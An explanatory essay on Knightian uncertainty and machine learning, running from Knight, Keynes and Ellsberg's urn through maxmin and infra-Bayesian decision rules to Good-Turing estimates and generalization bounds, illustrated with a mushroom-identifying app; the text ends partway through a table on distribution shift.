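# Knightian uncertainty and changing open worlds in machine learning

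## Risk, Knightian uncertainty and open worlds

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as a well-founded probability, either because the odds are unknown or because nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes. The economist Frank Knight distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where people know the possible outcomes and know or can estimate how likely each one is. The distinction matters for machine learning because most learning methods start from a sample of past cases and assume that later cases will resemble it. Systems built this way can handle risk well, but it is much less clear how they will handle situations their builders never thought of. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has largely left this problem out.

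### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits. If competition were perfect and everyone could foresee everything, prices would fall to costs, leaving no profit. Random losses alone do not change that. Knight borrowed the example of champagne makers, who know that a nearly constant share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to buyers. Fire insurance likewise turns losses into a fixed cost by pooling many building owners. Knight used the word "risk" for hazards that people can measure and therefore eliminate by grouping cases. He concluded that profit had to come from hazards that could not be measured this way, which he called uncertainty.

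Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is to calculate it. A perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on six, and a few hundred thousand throws would add nothing to that calculation. The second is to count past cases, as with fires, because no general principle gives the share of buildings that will burn. Knight called the remaining cases "estimates", and his example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Nobody can calculate the chance that this decision is a mistake, and there are too few similar decisions to count, because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique". The manufacturer may still express a degree of confidence as a fraction, but Knight thought it misleading to read that fraction as an objective probability. He also thought the boundary between counting and estimating was gradual, since no two house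 fires are quite alike and hardly any decision lacks all precedent.

An urn of unknown composition is a harder case than the die. Knight's urn holds red and black balls. One person knows that there are three red balls for every black one, so for this person drawing red is a risk with probability 3/4. Another person knows only that both colours are present. Knight conceded that the second person, if made to bet, would have to treat the colours as equally likely. So people can always act on a probability, even when it is based only on their ignorance.

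John Maynard Keynes reached a similar idea by a different route. In his *Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, he treated a probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies in a conclusion and held that this degree often has no numerical value, as Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. His best-known statement on uncertainty came later, in *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937). There he wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so, but that the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time are uncertain: "We simply do not know." For Keynes, as Dow (2019) puts it in *Risk and uncertainty*, quantifiable risk was the special case and uncertainty a matter of degree. Keynes also wrote that people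 cope by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants and by largely ignoring changes whose character they cannot know.

### Unknown odds and unforeseen outcomes

Someone predicting the draw from the urn or the price of copper can at least list the possible outcomes, even without knowing their odds. The ball will be red or black, and copper will have some price.

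The economists John Kay and Mervyn King give an example in which even the possible outcomes are unknown. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the probability of its invention, and once it existed the question was settled. "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel", they wrote, in a passage that Lehman and colleagues quote. In *Radical Uncertainty*, an article from the first months of Covid-19, Kay contrasts the wheel, which was unforeseen, with the pandemic, which was foreseen but had no meaningful probability. He and King had told readers of their book to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay sees no sense in asking how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

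Faulkner and colleagues make the difference precise using a person's "subjective space of possibilities", which is everything the person has imagined and regards as possible. A gambler who knows only European roulette, which has the numbers 1 to 36 and a single zero, might sit down at an American wheel, which also has a 00. The gambler gives each of 37 pockets a probability of 1/37, so the probabilities add up to one but leave out 00. A different gambler might know about 00 and wrongly rule it out. Europeans did this with black swans, which had been a byword for the impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

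Faulkner and colleagues point out that most of Keynes's examples, such as whether a war will break out, have known possible outcomes but unknown odds. They think Knight was mostly concerned with unknown odds too. Knight does mention occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but only as an addition to a list of other factors. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024) reviews his published and unpublished writings and concludes instead that his "true uncertainty" concerns what is possible or impossible. In this reading, it combines real indeterminism in the world with partial knowledge and subjective belief, which would make the wheel much more central to his theory.

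Whatever Knight meant, AI researchers now use "Knightian uncertainty" for both unknown odds and unforeseen outcomes. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin, 2021) illustrates it with a player who must choose among ten doors, each leading to a roulette wheel with different odds. The player knows the possible outcomes but not which odds apply. Lehman and colleagues mostly mean unforeseen outcomes, which are the harder problem for a learning system. A cautious designer can prepare for several sets of odds over the same list of outcomes, but can't assign odds to an outcome missing from the list.

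Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, popularized the vocabulary for this in 2002 when he spoke of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Engineers had used the last two terms since the 1950s. Lehman and colleagues add a fourth category.

| | Knowns | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Known knowns: deterministic situations with complete information | Known unknowns: risk, as with a die or with house fires |
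| **Unknown** | Unknown knowns: implicit knowledge that an agent has but cannot state | Unknown unknowns: Knightian uncertainty, as with the wheel before its invention |

The urn doesn't fit well into this classification. The gambler knows that its composition is unknown, which makes it a known unknown in Rumsfeld's sense, but Lehman and colleagues equate known unknowns with risk, where the odds are known or can be estimated. It is clearer to use "Knightian uncertainty" for both the urn and the wheel, and to reserve "unknown unknown" for the stronger form of that uncertainty, a possibility that neither the agent nor its designer has conceived of.

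### A mushroom app in a changing forest

Suppose a company builds a phone app that names a mushroom from a photograph and tells the user whether it is edible. The company collects 100,000 labelled photographs from the forests of one region and trains a neural network on them.

The usual theory of such training assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If *x* stands for a photograph and *y* for the species, every pair (*x*, *y*) is drawn separately from one fixed distribution *P*, both in the training set and in later use. Real photographs can easily fail to be independent, since twenty pictures of one mushroom by one hiker are not separate draws. For the distribution to remain the same, the process that produces the photographs must be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. Here, that would mean the same mix of species in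 users' photographs year after year. Kay accepts the use of probabilities for stationary processes, such as card games or the frequency of motor accidents, but thinks that people apply them far beyond such cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. For the mushroom app, the cause could be a dry summer, or a launch in a neighbouring country where a poisonous species that is rare in the original country is common. The app may then make more mistakes, even though every mushroom it is shown still belongs to a species on its list.

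A closed world contains only the kinds of situation present in training, while an open world keeps producing new ones. For example, a fungus from another continent arrives with imported timber, or growers breed a new variety. A standard classifier divides all of its probability among the species it knows, so it gives the newcomer a wrong name, possibly with great confidence. Lehman and colleagues make a related point with an imaginary agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness, and then meets an unknown kind whose features resemble those of edible ones. A network generalizing from its training data would classify the mushroom as edible. A prudent agent would leave it alone because it is new and a mistake could be fatal. They add that recognizing novelty is not enough, since the right response depends heavily on the particular situation.

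The company could also start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Its first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. That corpus would include field guides and descriptions of fungi from every continent, so far fewer mushrooms would be new to the app. But the corpus ends at some date, the model's knowledge cutoff, so it doesn't cover varieties bred later. The company would still not know which mushrooms could surprise the app.

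### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers use a pair of terms that resembles Knight's but does not quite match it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation that more data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that more information would reduce. In practice, epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, according to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025). Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty counts as aleatoric until someone measures the coin's physical state well enough to predict the result.

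The most widely used formula works with entropy, *H*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$\text{epistemic} = H[p(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(y\mid\theta)]\big]$$

Here θ is one setting of the model's parameters that is plausible given the training data. The first term is the total uncertainty of the model's average prediction across all plausible settings. The second is the average uncertainty of the predictions under each setting, which researchers take as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part therefore measures how much the predictions differ between settings.

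Suppose two settings of the mushroom app are equally plausible, and a photograph shows either a chanterelle or its poisonous lookalike. If one setting gives a 90% probability of chanterelle and the other gives 10%, the averaged prediction is 50%, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit. Each setting alone has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both settings give 50%, the total is again 1 bit, but none of it is epistemic.

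Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different quantities. They show that the formula only estimates how much uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be badly wrong.

Equating aleatoric uncertainty with risk and epistemic uncertainty with Knightian uncertainty is reasonable for the urn but fails for the newly arrived fungus. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) makes both matches, and treats "Knightian uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns" as other names for epistemic uncertainty. With the urn, ignorance of the mixture shrinks as we repeatedly draw a ball, note its colour and put it back. But if both settings of the app give the new fungus a 99% chance of being a chanterelle, total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and the epistemic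 part is zero, even though the app is wrong. Plausible settings do sometimes disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which would serve as an alarm, but Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against counting on it.

Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, therefore adds a third category, uncertainty about whether the chosen variables and categories are adequate at all, and links it to Knight. Fauriat argues that whatever falls outside them "does not appear at all", so it does not widen the error bars. The article synthesizes older literature and contains no experiment, and Fauriat had a language model write the prose. An experiment is hardly necessary on this point, because the entropy formula only adds up terms for outcomes already listed.

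### The blind spot

In a January 2025 paper, Joel Lehman, Tarek El-Gaaly, Tarin Ziyaee, Elliot Meyerson and Kenneth Stanley claim that machine learning largely overlooks one part of general intelligence, robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy, a rule mapping what it observes to what it does, by trial and error. They see two reasons for the neglect. First, the field's formal definitions usually assume that an agent will be used in the same world it was trained in, which rules out unknown unknowns from the start. Second, many researchers expect larger models and better algorithms to produce robustness as a by-product. Lehman and colleagues think this is optimistic when the methods assume that the problem does not exist. To show how far there is to go, they imagine a driving policy trained only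 in the United States and used on British roads zero-shot, meaning without any training data from there. Human drivers manage this, though uncomfortably, but in early 2025 Lehman and colleagues thought it exceedingly ambitious for a machine.

Lehman and colleagues define robustness to Knightian uncertainty as the capacity to succeed in new and unforeseeable situations, or at least to fail gracefully. Some policies can cope with an unimagined event better than others, even though nobody can prepare a specific response to it. Their example is an aircraft that carries more fuel than its route requires. The extra fuel is a small waste on a normal day, but it helps with many kinds of trouble that nobody had to list beforehand. They also think that optimizing hard against the risks one has listed can make matters worse. Before the 2007 subprime crisis, lenders and investors relied on models in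 which defaults on risky mortgages could not become highly correlated, and they took on more danger because, according to the models, it was contained.

Lehman and colleagues argue for these claims but do not test them experimentally. They assume Knight's distinction is valid, though economists such as Milton Friedman rejected it. They offer biological evolution as a "proof-by-example" that a process without foresight can produce creatures able to cope with the unforeseen. They grant that the failures of current models are "a moving target", so their examples of fragile systems support the argument less strongly than their analysis of what training rewards.

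That analysis depends on a contrast between two strategies for an open world. Most current machine learning follows the first, anticipate-and-train. Developers collect a varied set of problems, add whatever new situations they can imagine, and train a single policy on the whole set until it stops improving. They then release it into a world that keeps changing. The mushroom company does this when it adds pictures of wet, damaged and half-eaten specimens. Training rewards the policy for doing well on the situations developers anticipated. For everything else, developers rely on generalization, the hope that a policy good at many known problems will also be good at the next unknown one.

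Diversify-and-filter starts from many solutions and keeps changing them. Each is a bet on how to last in a future that nobody can describe, and later, unplanned challenges remove the ones that fail. Lehman and colleagues see evolution, market competition and science working largely in this way. Nobody has to define the challenges in advance because they arise over time, and a solution that has survived many of them while remaining adaptable is a better prospect than an untested one. The order of events matters because each solution must face problems that arose after it did, unlike a policy trained on one big shuffled collection of problems. Lehman and colleagues see nothing that prevents machine learning from adopting more of this strategy. However, it needs a steady supply of failures, and in a mushroom app those are safe only if nobody eats mushrooms based on its answers.

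## Can every uncertainty be given a probability?

Many statisticians and economists think Knight's distinction makes no practical difference. They argue that people have to act whether or not they know the odds, and that an observer can infer probabilities from their choices. Milton Friedman, whom Lehman and colleagues quote as a typical sceptic, wrote that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". Knight himself had conceded this for someone forced to bet on a draw from an urn whose contents are unknown.

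### Probabilities from bets

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti turned this idea into a definition in the 1930s. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if copper costs more than a certain amount in twenty years. A person's probability for that event is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Someone who names 30 cents has a probability of 0.3, however little they know about copper. But a person who would pay 60 cents for this ticket and 60 cents for one on the opposite outcome would spend $1.20 to receive a certain $1. De Finetti showed that people avoid such guaranteed losses only if their prices obey the laws of probability.

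The American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result from preferences in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that a reasonable person's preferences between acts should meet. One of them, the sure-thing principle, is that if two acts have the same result whenever some event happens, that shared result should not affect which act the person prefers. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average.

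De Finetti's argument depends on the buying and selling prices being the same. Someone might buy the copper ticket at 20 cents or less, sell it at 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Nobody can trap this person into a certain loss. Refusing is also a choice, as a Bayesian can answer, but it shows only that the person's probability lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, addresses the philosopher John Norton's complaint that Bayesians can't distinguish neutral evidence from evidence against a claim. A forager with no idea which of 1,000 species a mushroom belongs to might give each of them 0.1%, the same figure that strong evidence against a species could produce. Benétreau-Dupin proposes using a family of probability distributions instead of one.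 Bayesians can also record the difference in a single distribution over the unknown odds. *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty* (2015) does this for people who are unsure of the parameter that governs their future income, and finds that they may take precautions that look excessive to an outsider. But when a Bayesian bets on one draw from an urn, only the average of their beliefs about its composition affects the choice.

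Savage himself saw a limit to his theory, which requires a complete list of the possible states of the world and of each act's consequences in each state. He compared this to the proverb "look before you leap", and thought that nobody could follow it fully even when planning a picnic or playing chess. He therefore meant the theory for "small worlds", simplified problems in which a person can list the relevant possibilities beforehand. Lehman and colleagues make the same point with the example of a caveman, who has no basis for estimating the year in which people will invent graphics processors. They think that Friedman in effect blames people for failing to foresee everything, and that machine-learning researchers tend to blame whoever designed the training environment instead.

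Some Bayesians accept this limit. Jaffe, in *Knightian Uncertainty*, holds that probabilities exist in people's heads and not in nature, but that Bayes' theorem can't handle events nobody has thought of, because it needs a model that already includes the possible outcomes. *Presbyter takes Knight* considers insurers facing an unprecedented change in liability settlements and finds Bayesian methods good enough for forecasting and decisions there, with one exception concerning the sample space, the list of possible outcomes. The Bayesian objection is therefore strong when the odds are unknown, since people can always name a price, but much weaker when nobody has listed the outcomes.

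### Ellsberg's urn

When the odds are unknown, many people don't choose as Savage's theory requires. Daniel Ellsberg made this famous in 1961 with an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. A person chooses between bets A and B, and then between C and D. A winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Expected payoff with 30 black and 30 yellow | Lowest expected payoff over all mixtures |
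|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| B | Black | $33.33 | $0 |
| C | Red or yellow | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| D | Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Someone who considers every mixture equally likely should be indifferent in both cases, and no other prior (a probability distribution held before seeing the evidence) explains both choices. Let *q* be the person's probability of drawing black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − *q*. Preferring A to B means *q* is less than 1/3. Preferring D to C means 2/3 is greater than 1/3 + (2/3 − *q*), so *q* must be more than 1/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because C and D are A and B with an added prize for yellow.

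Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave these preferences a formal basis in 1989 with maxmin expected utility. Their rule replaces the single prior with a credal set, a set of probability distributions used when the evidence does not pick one out. It ranks each act *f* by its lowest expected utility over the credal set *C*:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

For Ellsberg's urn, every distribution in *C* gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability from 0 to 2/3, and yellow the rest. If utility rises with money, the rule ranks the options by the figures in the last column of the table, so it ranks A above B and D above C, as most people do. If the credal set contains only one distribution, the rule becomes ordinary expected utility.

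The common choices do not prove that people use this rule. Nate Soares, a researcher in AI safety, defended the Bayesian view in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, including *Knightian uncertainty* (2014). One of his explanations is that people suspect whoever offers the bets of leaving out the black balls before offering A and B, and the yellow balls before offering C and D. A Bayesian who expects this will also choose A and D. Experimenters can weaken that explanation by letting people choose the winning colour themselves.

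### Objections to maxmin

Soares argues that maxmin isn't even a good way to be cautious. In one of his examples, a person must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is. In both boxes, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000. In the first box, it has a 1% chance of gaining $99,300, for an average gain of $3, and drawer B pays $2. In the second box, drawer A has a 1% chance of gaining $99,500, for an average gain of $5, and drawer B pays $10. Drawer A's worst average is $3 and drawer B's is $2, so someone who applies maxmin to dollars opens drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Maxmin guards against uncertainty about the box but not against the known risk of loss inside it, because it uses only the average payoff for each box.

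Soares would put caution into the utilities instead, by counting a large loss as worse than its dollar value. That would solve the drawer problem, but it would also solve it for maxmin, since Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses utilities too. The example shows that aversion to unknown odds is different from aversion to large losses, but not that either is a mistake.

A second example is harder to answer. Someone who hasn't heard the result of a finished tennis match between two players uses a credal set in which the first player's probability of having won ranges from 0 to 1. If they follow maxmin, they will refuse to bet on either player even at a billion to one, because the player they name may have lost. They could instead toss a fair coin to choose which player to bet on. Before the toss, this plan has a 50% chance of winning whoever won the match, so they will accept it under maxmin. Once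 the toss has settled which player to bet on, however, they will refuse the bet again.

Decision theorists call this a failure of dynamic consistency. A person makes the best plan by their own standards, learns something they had allowed for, and then abandons the plan. Ellsberg's urn produces the same problem. Suppose yellow always pays $100 and the person must also bet on red or black. Before the draw, betting on black is equivalent to bet D and betting on red to bet C, so the maxmin choice is black. Someone then looks at the ball and truthfully announces that it isn't yellow. If the person updates every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. The maxmin choice is now red. A person who foresaw this switch would pay to avoid hearing the announcement.

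Soares also objects that people who follow maxmin have to play defensively forever, even if things keep going well for them. This is true only if the credal set never changes. Someone who learns that the urn contains at least 40 black balls can rule out every mixture with fewer. The worst expected payoff from betting on black is then $44.44, so a person following maxmin would choose B over A. This raises the question of how a learner should shrink its credal set in general.

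### A learning theory built on credal sets

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to build a theory of learning on such sets, with an updating rule that keeps plans consistent. Vanessa Kosoy originated almost all of its ideas and theorems, and a pseudonymous co-author, Diffractor, wrote them up in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They object mainly that the guarantees of Bayesian learning usually assume realizability, meaning that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. A learner in the real world can't meet this condition, because the world contains the learner itself and may contain even more complex agents.

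An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. Diffractor gives the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The hypothesis doesn't constrain the remaining bits, so it corresponds to the set of all distributions that fit the pattern. The learner treats the choice among these distributions as Knightian uncertainty and follows the policy with the best worst case.

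Updating each distribution separately would bring back the trouble with Ellsberg's urn. It would also ignore how well each distribution had predicted the observation, even if one had given it a probability of 0.5 and another only 0.01. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore also keeps, for each distribution, the probability it gave to the observation and the expected value the learner would have received in the cases that the observation has ruled out.

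Applied to Ellsberg's urn with *k* black balls, the announcement "not yellow" leaves red with a weight of 30/90 and black with *k*/90. The ruled-out yellow case had been worth $100 × (60 − *k*)/90, and the learner adds this amount to the value of either bet:

$$V_k(\text{red}) = 100\cdot\frac{30 + (60-k)}{90}, \qquad V_k(\text{black}) = 100\cdot\frac{k + (60-k)}{90}$$

The value of red is lowest when *k* is 60, at $33.33. The value of black is $66.67 for every *k*, so the learner keeps to its plan and bets on black. The learner is consistent, but its choice now depends on a payment that can no longer happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the learner would have chosen red with the same information about the ball. Someone who accepts Savage's sure-thing principle will not consider this an improvement.

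*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applies these ideas to bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, or "arms", and observes the outcome. In the usual version, each arm has one fixed distribution of outcomes. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed credal set that the learner does not know, and in every round an adversary may pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Kosoy compares the learner's performance with that of a player who knows every credal set but not the adversary's choices.

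Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which a computer can do this efficiently. The computer's total shortfall against the better-informed player grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Their simplest algorithm starts with too narrow a guess about which average outcomes are possible. It tries any arm for which the guess allows no outcome, and otherwise plays the arm with the best guessed worst case. It plays that arm many times, averages the results and widens the guess if the average falls outside it. The algorithm may never discover everything the adversary could do, but possibilities that the adversary never uses don't hurt it.

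This answers the complaint that a cautious learner can never learn from good treatment, but only in a narrow setting. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm. A more important limitation for unforeseen events is that the learner starts with a known set of possible outcomes, a known reward for each, and a known class of hypotheses that includes a true, though partial, description of the world.

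In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. In an environment with unknown odds, it had better worst-case results than classical reinforcement-learning agents. This is an encouraging sign that the mathematics can run on a computer, but weaker evidence of general robustness, because the agent chooses its actions by the same worst-case standard used to evaluate it. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

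### Leaving room for the unlisted

The simplest way to allow for the unforeseen is to give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". Soares recommends this for people who know that their list of hypotheses is incomplete. For example, someone forecasting a cure for Alzheimer's disease within 70 years can ask whether surprises in general would make a cure more or less likely, and adjust the forecast to match. They can also expect to revise it substantially later.

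A post on the same forum, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, suggests answering some questions with three probabilities: that the answer is yes, that it is no, and that the question is the wrong one to ask. Its example is someone 200 years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person might have allowed for sciences not yet invented, but would hardly have thought of computer science. The post proposes basing the third probability on the quality of one's evidence, such as how many successful predictions one has made on the subject, because the content of the missing possibility is by definition unknown.

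This approach gives the unforeseen a probability, but that probability is difficult to update. Updating with Bayes' theorem requires knowing how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "something else" makes no predictions. Suppose the mushroom app starts with a 65% probability of chanterelle, 30% for its poisonous lookalike and 5% for something else. It then detects an unusual gill pattern, which 2% of chanterelles and 1% of lookalikes have. The probability of "something else" rises to only about 6% if 2% of all other mushrooms have this pattern, but to 61% if half of them do. The ratio of chanterelle to lookalike is 13 to 3 either way, but the app's model provides no way to estimate how common the pattern is among other mushrooms.

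*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* also argues that a catch-all probability seldom affects decisions, because people can hardly base decisions on possibilities they can't conceive of. That seems right for specific preparations, but it gives too little weight to general ones, such as the aircraft's spare fuel, which become more attractive as the catch-all probability rises.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø instead studied how someone should revise their probabilities when they become aware of a new possibility. Ordinary Bayesian learning removes possibilities from a fixed list, whereas growing awareness makes the list longer. Their 2013 theory, "reverse Bayesianism", makes room for the new possibility by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. The gambler who knew only European roulette should still consider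 the 37 familiar pockets equally likely after noticing the 00 on an American wheel.

The theory does not determine how much probability the 00 should receive. The symmetry of the wheel suggests 1/38, but there is no such symmetry for a fungus from another continent. Keeping the old ratios is also a mistake when the discovery is evidence about them. If the new fungus kills birches, a forager should lower the probability of finding species that grow with birch. The rule also applies only after the discovery, so it cannot help the first person to eat the fungus.

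### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the probability of a new kind of thing without listing what it might be. Alan Turing devised a method for this during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a sample of *N* items contains *N*₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen kind as *N*₁/*N*. A mycologist who has collected 1,000 mushrooms and found 50 species only once would estimate a 5% chance that the next mushroom belongs to a species not yet in the collection.

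To see why this works, imagine taking one mushroom out of the collection at random. There is a 5% chance that its species appears nowhere among the other 999, so it would have been new to someone who had collected only those. If all the mushrooms come independently from the same source, the last one is no different in this respect from any other. In symbols, if species *s* has probability *p*ₛ, then

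$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{N} = \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)^{N-1}$$

The right-hand side is the average probability that one more draw will produce a species not seen in the first *N* − 1 draws. Statisticians call the total probability of all unseen species the missing mass.

This answers the claim that nobody can assign a probability to the unforeseen, because the mycologist doesn't need to have imagined any of the missing species. However, the estimate gives only their combined probability, not how many there are, what they look like or whether any of them is deadly.

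*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, published in 2025, uses the missing mass to answer Lehman and colleagues. It accepts that Bayesian methods traditionally work only in closed worlds, because they need a distribution over all possible outcomes. But a language model has a distribution over every possible sequence of text, so it already covers any unknown unknown that someone could describe in words, either as a rare event or as part of the missing mass. In the earlier fourfold table, this turns unknown unknowns into unknown knowns, which the model covers without anyone having stated them.

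This is partly right. A large model may well mention a danger that its user had never considered, which is then no longer unforeseen for that user. But giving every string a positive probability achieves very little. Language models write text in small units called tokens, and a program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would do the same. It would give any particular 20-token description of the new fungus a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The program would contain no information about fungi, yet it would cover the new fungus in the same formal sense as the language model.

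A trained model's probabilities reflect far more knowledge, but they are primarily probabilities of text. The chance that a model writes "a deadly new fungus has reached Kent" depends on the kind of text it is continuing, and would be higher in a thriller than in a tax return. To get a forecast, someone must either have already thought of the fungus and ask about it, or ask for possible surprises in general. Even then, as Lehman and colleagues point out, there is no theoretical reason to expect a sensible probability for an input far from the training data, although a neural network will produce one for any input.

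*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* concedes that choosing priors for things beyond the model's knowledge "remains problematic". Its method measures how much a particular source of information, such as a clarifying question to the user, would reduce the model's uncertainty, but someone has to think of that source beforehand.

A sensible probability, like recognizing novelty, does not settle what to do. If the app correctly estimates a 5% chance that a mushroom belongs to a species it has never seen, a hungry user should leave it alone, while a botanist should pick it and send it to a laboratory. The designer may not have given the app any suitable action for a completely different kind of surprise.

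The accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate also depends on the source staying the same. If the mycologist collects all 1,000 mushrooms in August and infested timber arrives in October, the August collection still gives an estimate of 5%, whether the timber brings one new species or a hundred. Fresh samples would raise the estimate only after the new species had begun to turn up.

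## What a learner gains from a world that stays the same

The Good-Turing estimate and most of the theory of learning from examples need a source that stays the same. Assuming such a source lets researchers guarantee how well a model will do on cases it has never seen, even if nobody knows how likely those cases are.

### A guarantee from 10,000 photographs

Suppose a simpler version of the mushroom app only has to separate edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. It tests a fixed list of *H* = 1,000,000 candidate rules on *n* = 10,000 labelled photographs and picks one. A rule's training error is the share of these photographs it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a new photograph wrong. The company can measure only the training error, but its users depend on the true error.

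Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets out the standard argument that connects the two:

1. Take a single rule, chosen before anyone looks at the photographs, and score 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer. The training error is the average score. Because all photographs, old and new, come from one distribution, every score has the same expected value, and that value is the true error. This step uses identical distribution.
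2. Because the photographs are separate draws, the average seldom ends up far from its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of a gap of ε or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step uses independence.
3. The app picks its rule after seeing the photographs, so it might pick one that was merely lucky. The probability that at least one of the *H* rules has such a gap is at most *H* times the probability for a single rule. This step needs neither assumption.

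Setting the result, $2He^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, equal to a small probability *d* and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − *d*, every rule on the list satisfies

$$|\text{training error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2H/d)}{2n}}$$

For *d* = 0.05, the right-hand side is the square root of 17.5/20,000, or 0.0296. The company can therefore be 95% confident that training error and true error differ by no more than about 3 percentage points, whichever rule the app picks. If that rule gets 2% of the training photographs wrong, it should get at most about 5% of new ones wrong.

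Adding rules to the list widens the margin only slightly, because *H* appears only inside a logarithm. With a trillion rules instead of a million, the margin would be 4 points. The distribution doesn't appear in the formula, so the company does not need to know which species are common. The company is using Knight's second way of arriving at a probability, counting past cases, which works with unknown odds as long as they stay fixed.

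A neural network has too many possible settings for this simple count to be useful. More refined bounds count the ways a network could label a sample, but Zhao notes that they become informative only when there are roughly as many examples as parameters, and many networks have far more parameters than examples. In practice, developers test the finished network on photographs they kept out of training. The formula then applies with *H* = 1, and 10,000 test photographs give a margin of 1.4 points for a network of any size. The test photographs must still be independent and come from the distribution that users will face.

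More data can make up for a lack of independence. If the 10,000 photographs show only 500 mushrooms, 20 times each, and a rule always gives the same answer for the same mushroom, then *n* is effectively 500 and the margin grows from 3 points to 13. The company can fix this by photographing more mushrooms. But if users take the app to a different forest, more photographs from the old one only give a more precise estimate of the rule's error there, which may differ from its error in the new forest.

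The guarantee also counts all mistakes equally. If a deadly species appears in one photograph out of 1,000, always calling it edible adds only 0.1 percentage points to a rule's error rate.

### Three kinds of shift

If *x* is a photograph and *y* is the right answer, their joint distribution can be split into the probability of each photograph, $P(x)$, and the probability of each answer given the photograph, $P(y\mid x)$, or into $P(y)$ and $P(x\mid y)$. Researchers classify distribution shifts by which of these parts changes.

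| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, how common each kind of photograph is | $P(y\mid x)$, the right answer for a given photograph | After a wet autumn, users photograph more slug-eaten mushrooms |
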